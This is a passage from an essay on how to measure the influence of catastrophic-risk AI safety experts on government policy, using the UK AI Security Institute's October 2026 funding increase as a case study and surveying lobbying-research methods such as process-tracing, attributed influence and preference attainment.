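These rules protect ARIA's decisions and confidential information, but a former adviser who becomes a lobbyist still knows who makes decisions in Downing Street and which arguments work on them. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Onwurah believed questions remained after the resignation. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now face the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant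 to champion them against American dominance.

It is hard to say whether the move increased or reduced the influence of catastrophic-risk experts. Clifford could take the safety concerns of Anthropic's scientists to governments around the world, or he could use his contacts to win contracts or lighter rules. AISI's staff numbers don't reflect the move, since he was not on its staff. With a register of career moves, researchers could at least identify the people to follow, then look at what they asked governments for in their new jobs.

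### Whether anyone acts on the tests

An institute can have plenty of money and excellent scientists without affecting what companies release. In an October 2026 Cabinet Office announcement, Narayan told AI developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he gave no example of a company that had delayed or withdrawn a model because of AISI's results.

There is some evidence of smaller effects. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that testers from AISI and the US centre had found. But companies choose which of these cases to publicise, and fixing a fault costs them far less than cancelling a release.

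To study how test results are used, a researcher could record whether, after each test, the company did nothing, repaired a fault, restricted the model or postponed its release, and whether the government changed a policy. The researcher would need to know when the institute sent its findings and what the company had planned before receiving them. Without knowing the earlier plan, the researcher could mistake a commercial delay for a safety decision.

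The study should also continue after release. Wallich told GovInsider that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment and that some risks appear only once people use a system. Such a study would be much harder in the United States because the centre stopped publishing its reports in 2026.

### People and money outside the budget

Mahmood puts the US centre's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees, about as many as its $10 million would pay for. Borrowed staff could make its actual workforce larger. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow people from universities, non-profits and some research centres, which may share the cost. If the centre borrowed five researchers at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each, and their universities paid half, it would receive $875,000 of free labour, equal to nearly 9 per cent of its annual appropriation.

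Mahmood wants agencies to use these loans more. He also wants the centre to have preferential access to the US Tech Force, a federal programme that plans to place 1,000 technologists in government for one or two years. For the Pentagon, he suggests a part-time reserve whose members could serve up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. If other agencies did the same, it would become much harder to distinguish a government's experts from a company's.

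Private money can pay to train experts before they join a government. Wallich now manages the Astra Fellowship for AI safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. If one of its fellows later joins AISI, AISI's accounts will include the fellow's salary but not the cost of the training. The Federation of American Scientists also discusses a possible NIST Foundation, a charity that could raise philanthropic money and run fellowships to support NIST's work.

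Private funding makes it harder to infer influence from budgets. It can bring more people who worry about catastrophe into government than the budget suggests, and donors can choose which specialists to train. But because the government doesn't pay for this help, accepting it is weaker evidence of the government's own priorities.

Classified work is the hardest to count, and security clearance affects who takes part in it. Wallich says that British rules can prevent experts who have not lived in the country for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. AI safety researchers come from many countries, so such rules probably favour security officials over catastrophic-risk experts in the meetings that outsiders cannot observe.

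The hidden effort may still be fairly small. In 2025 the American military command for the Middle East acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Mahmood quotes its chief data officer as believing that nobody else in the Defense Department had that much AI computing on classified networks. Commercial data centres were then using tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. If the officer was right, the department could not have been running a large secret model-testing programme on its own classified machines that year.

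### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists have faced these problems for decades in their research on lobbying. Dür sorts their methods into tracing the process behind a decision, asking people which groups had influence, and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted. He explains that no single method is enough because groups can influence governments in several ways. They can lobby decision-makers directly, campaign to change public opinion or help to choose who holds office. Businesses can also have influence without asking for anything, because ministers worry about where businesses will invest. And a group may have its effect when officials first draft a proposal, long before outsiders are watching.

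**Process-tracing** follows a decision step by step. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it did, whom it met, how decision-makers responded and whether the decision reflected the group's ideas. Maria Green Cowles used the method to study the role of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, in the Single European Act of the 1980s. She argued that the group had influence based on its access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and timing.

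Process-tracing lets a researcher learn enough about one decision to consider other explanations for it. It tends to underestimate influence, because important conversations leave no record and a strict researcher who cannot find one link in the chain may conclude that it never existed. Researchers also lack a common standard for what counts as a lot of influence. Dür describes a study of oil companies that strongly opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and succeeded in avoiding it. Its author still judged them not particularly influential, because they had affected only technical questions.

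**Attributed influence** is the influence that people believe a group had. Researchers usually measure it by surveying the group itself, its rivals or outside observers. A survey is fairly easy to run, and respondents can take every channel into account, including private ones. But the answers measure reputation, and a group may exaggerate its success to please its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In research on European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power.

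Much of the peak-and-decline account describes attributed influence. Leicht, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others close to the field judged how much influence it had gained or lost, and many based their judgement on the Paris summit. Dür warns that prominent cases can bias an observer's view of a group's overall influence, and that experts may repeat what everyone already believes. The second problem is a real danger in a small community whose members read one another's essays.

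**Preference attainment** compares the outcome with what each group wanted. It can detect the results of secret lobbying, since researchers don't need to observe the lobbying itself. They can also apply it to many decisions, where mistakes about individual cases may cancel out. It tends to overestimate influence, because a group can get what it wants by luck or because a more powerful ally wanted the same thing. Researchers must also find out what each group really wanted, which is difficult because groups often ask for more than they expect to get.

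The results also depend on the reversion point, which is what would have happened without a new decision. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of success change when researchers take it into account. If *w* is what a group wanted, *o* the outcome and *r* the reversion point, the simple measure is the distance |*w* − *o*|. Including the reversion point gives |*w* − *r*| − |*w* − *o*|, which is how much closer the decision brought the outcome to what the group wanted.

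### Britain's October 2026 decision as a test case

The decision to give AISI an extra £120 million is a good one to study because it is recent, specific and important to several groups. A researcher should first separate the amount of money, the kinds of work it was for and the lack of new legal powers, because experts may have influenced one of these and failed to influence another.

Process-tracing starts with establishing when officials settled on the sum. Taylor published her article on whether AISI was still fit for purpose on the afternoon of 23 October, and the Treasury announced the money at six the next morning, but it must have prepared the package well before the article appeared. Onwurah's letter of 4 September, on whether voluntary commitments were still enough, came early enough to have influenced the decision, as did any advice Leung gave before she stepped back.

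Researchers would also need to trace the reasons officials gave. HM Treasury argued that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Twelve days earlier, the Cabinet Office had named loss of control as a risk to essential services. If AISI's original bid cited loss of control as a reason for the money and the Treasury left it out of the announcement, the experts may have had more influence than the published text suggests. The case for their influence is weaker if the bid never mentioned it.

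| Evidence to collect | What it could show |
|---|---|
| AISI's bid for the money, including early drafts | When AISI asked, how much it wanted and for what work |
| Treasury officials' advice to the chancellor | Why they chose £120 million and what they would have done otherwise |
| Bids for the biosecurity and cyber items in the package | Whether AISI did better than other security programmes |
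| Briefings and meeting notes from the prime minister's office | Whether ministers heard the experts' case before they decided |
| Letters from AI companies, MPs and campaigners | Who else asked for a larger AISI |
| Interviews with Healey, Narayan and their officials | Which arguments they remember and which they rejected |
| Interviews with Leung, Ilott and AISI's directors | What they asked for and did not get |
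| Interviews with security officials and company staff | Whether they wanted the same increase for other reasons |

Most of these documents are not public. Officials can refuse freedom of information requests to protect policy advice or national security, and government papers normally reach the National Archives only after about 20 years. A researcher working now would have to rely heavily on interviews, with the problems of memory and self-interest that Dür describes. Parliamentary committees can sometimes obtain more information. McDonald's letter to Onwurah gave the dates on which officials had dealt with Clifford's new job, and a committee could ask for similar dates on AISI's budget.

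A survey could then ask everyone involved to divide 100 points among the possible influences, such as AISI's scientists, outside experts, security agencies, companies, MPs and the summer's incidents. The researcher should report each group's answers separately, because the differences between groups are the most useful information and an average would hide them. If AISI's scientists gave themselves 50 points and Treasury officials gave them 10, the researcher should look for documents that explain the gap. If Treasury officials also gave them 50, that would be much stronger evidence of the scientists' influence, because officials usually prefer to say that they made up their own minds.

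To compare preferences, the researcher needs to know what each group wanted before the announcement. The figures below are invented, except for the £60 million a year that AISI would have received anyway. If the Treasury spreads the new money over four years, as assumed here, AISI would receive £90 million a year.

| Group | Annual budget it wanted | Distance from £90m | Improvement on £60m |
|---|---|---|---|
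| Treasury officials | £60m | £30m | −£30m |
| Security officials | £90m | £0 | £30m |
| Moderate catastrophic-risk experts | £120m | £30m | £30m |
| Ambitious catastrophic-risk experts | £200m | £110m | £30m |

Measured by simple distance, the moderate experts did no better than the Treasury officials who opposed any increase, and the ambitious experts did worst of all. When the measure accounts for the reversion point, both groups of experts gained as much as the security officials. This second measure is fairer, but because the gains are equal, it can't separate the experts' influence from that of the security officials. Only the documents and interviews could show which of them had persuaded the Treasury.

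One version of the method, called paired comparison, gives a point to whichever group in each pair was closer to the final decision. Dür notes that this penalises groups with extreme positions, even if they moved the decision a long way. Many catastrophic-risk experts want far more than governments have offered, so paired comparison would tend to score them as failures. It also takes much more work as groups are added. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* groups, so going from six groups to twelve raises the number of pairs from 15 to 66.

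Several findings would count against expert influence on the October decision:

- The Treasury fixed the sum before AISI, Leung or any outside expert had made a case for it.
- Security agencies proposed the same increase independently, for work on cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- Every security programme in the package received about the same share of what it had asked for, which would suggest a general decision to spend more on security.
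- AISI asked for money to study loss of control, and ministers paid only for other work.
- Ministers and officials who had no reason to play down the experts' role could not remember any advice from them that changed the decision.

A missing memo should not count as evidence against the experts' account, because it could mean either that nobody gave the advice or that somebody gave it by telephone. Only a document or a consistent set of recollections that contradicts their account should count.

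The three methods may still disagree. For example, the experts might have got most of what they wanted and have a strong reputation for influence, while the documents contain no trace of them. Dür suggests combining methods because process-tracing tends to find too little influence and preference attainment tends to find too much, but he gives no general rule for reconciling their results. Publishing all three results would be more honest in such a case than averaging them into one score.

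One decision is also too few to show whether influence rose or fell between 2023 and 2026. Dür calls for larger studies and cites an American one in which researchers collected 98 issues by asking randomly chosen lobbyists what they had worked on most recently. The researchers found that a group's money was a poor predictor of its success. A similar study of AI policy could ask officials and experts in several countries the same question. The sample would include routine decisions as well as summits, and failures such as the British AI bill that ministers never introduced.

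### In defence of budgets and headcounts

A study like this would take years, and much of it would depend on what people were willing to say. Simple indicators avoid both problems. Anyone can look up AISI's planned budget and get the same answer, whereas two researchers who interview the same official may hear different accounts. Dür similarly argues that others can repeat large studies after a few years, while interview-based case studies are difficult to replicate. Being able to repeat a measurement matters here because the dispute is about change over time.

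Spending is also harder to fake than words, because departments eventually have to publish audited accounts, while a speech about the dangers of AI requires no similar follow-up. A minister can still announce the same sum twice or describe old plans as new before the accounts come out.

Above all, a budget shows what a government gave up to fund something. The British government gave AISI £120 million. With that money, it could instead have trebled its £60 million addition to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, or paid for twelve years of its new research on AI and jobs, at £10 million a year. Ministers had good political reasons to do either, so their choice is evidence of how much they valued AISI's work, regardless of who persuaded them.

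Researchers can also use budgets and headcounts to choose which decisions to study in detail. The increase in October 2026 deserves such a study because it departed from a plan to keep the budget flat for four years. The plan itself deserves one too, because DSIT published it in October 2025, when the experts had supposedly lost their influence and a much deeper cut would have surprised nobody. Process-tracing might show whether someone inside government had successfully argued against such a cut.
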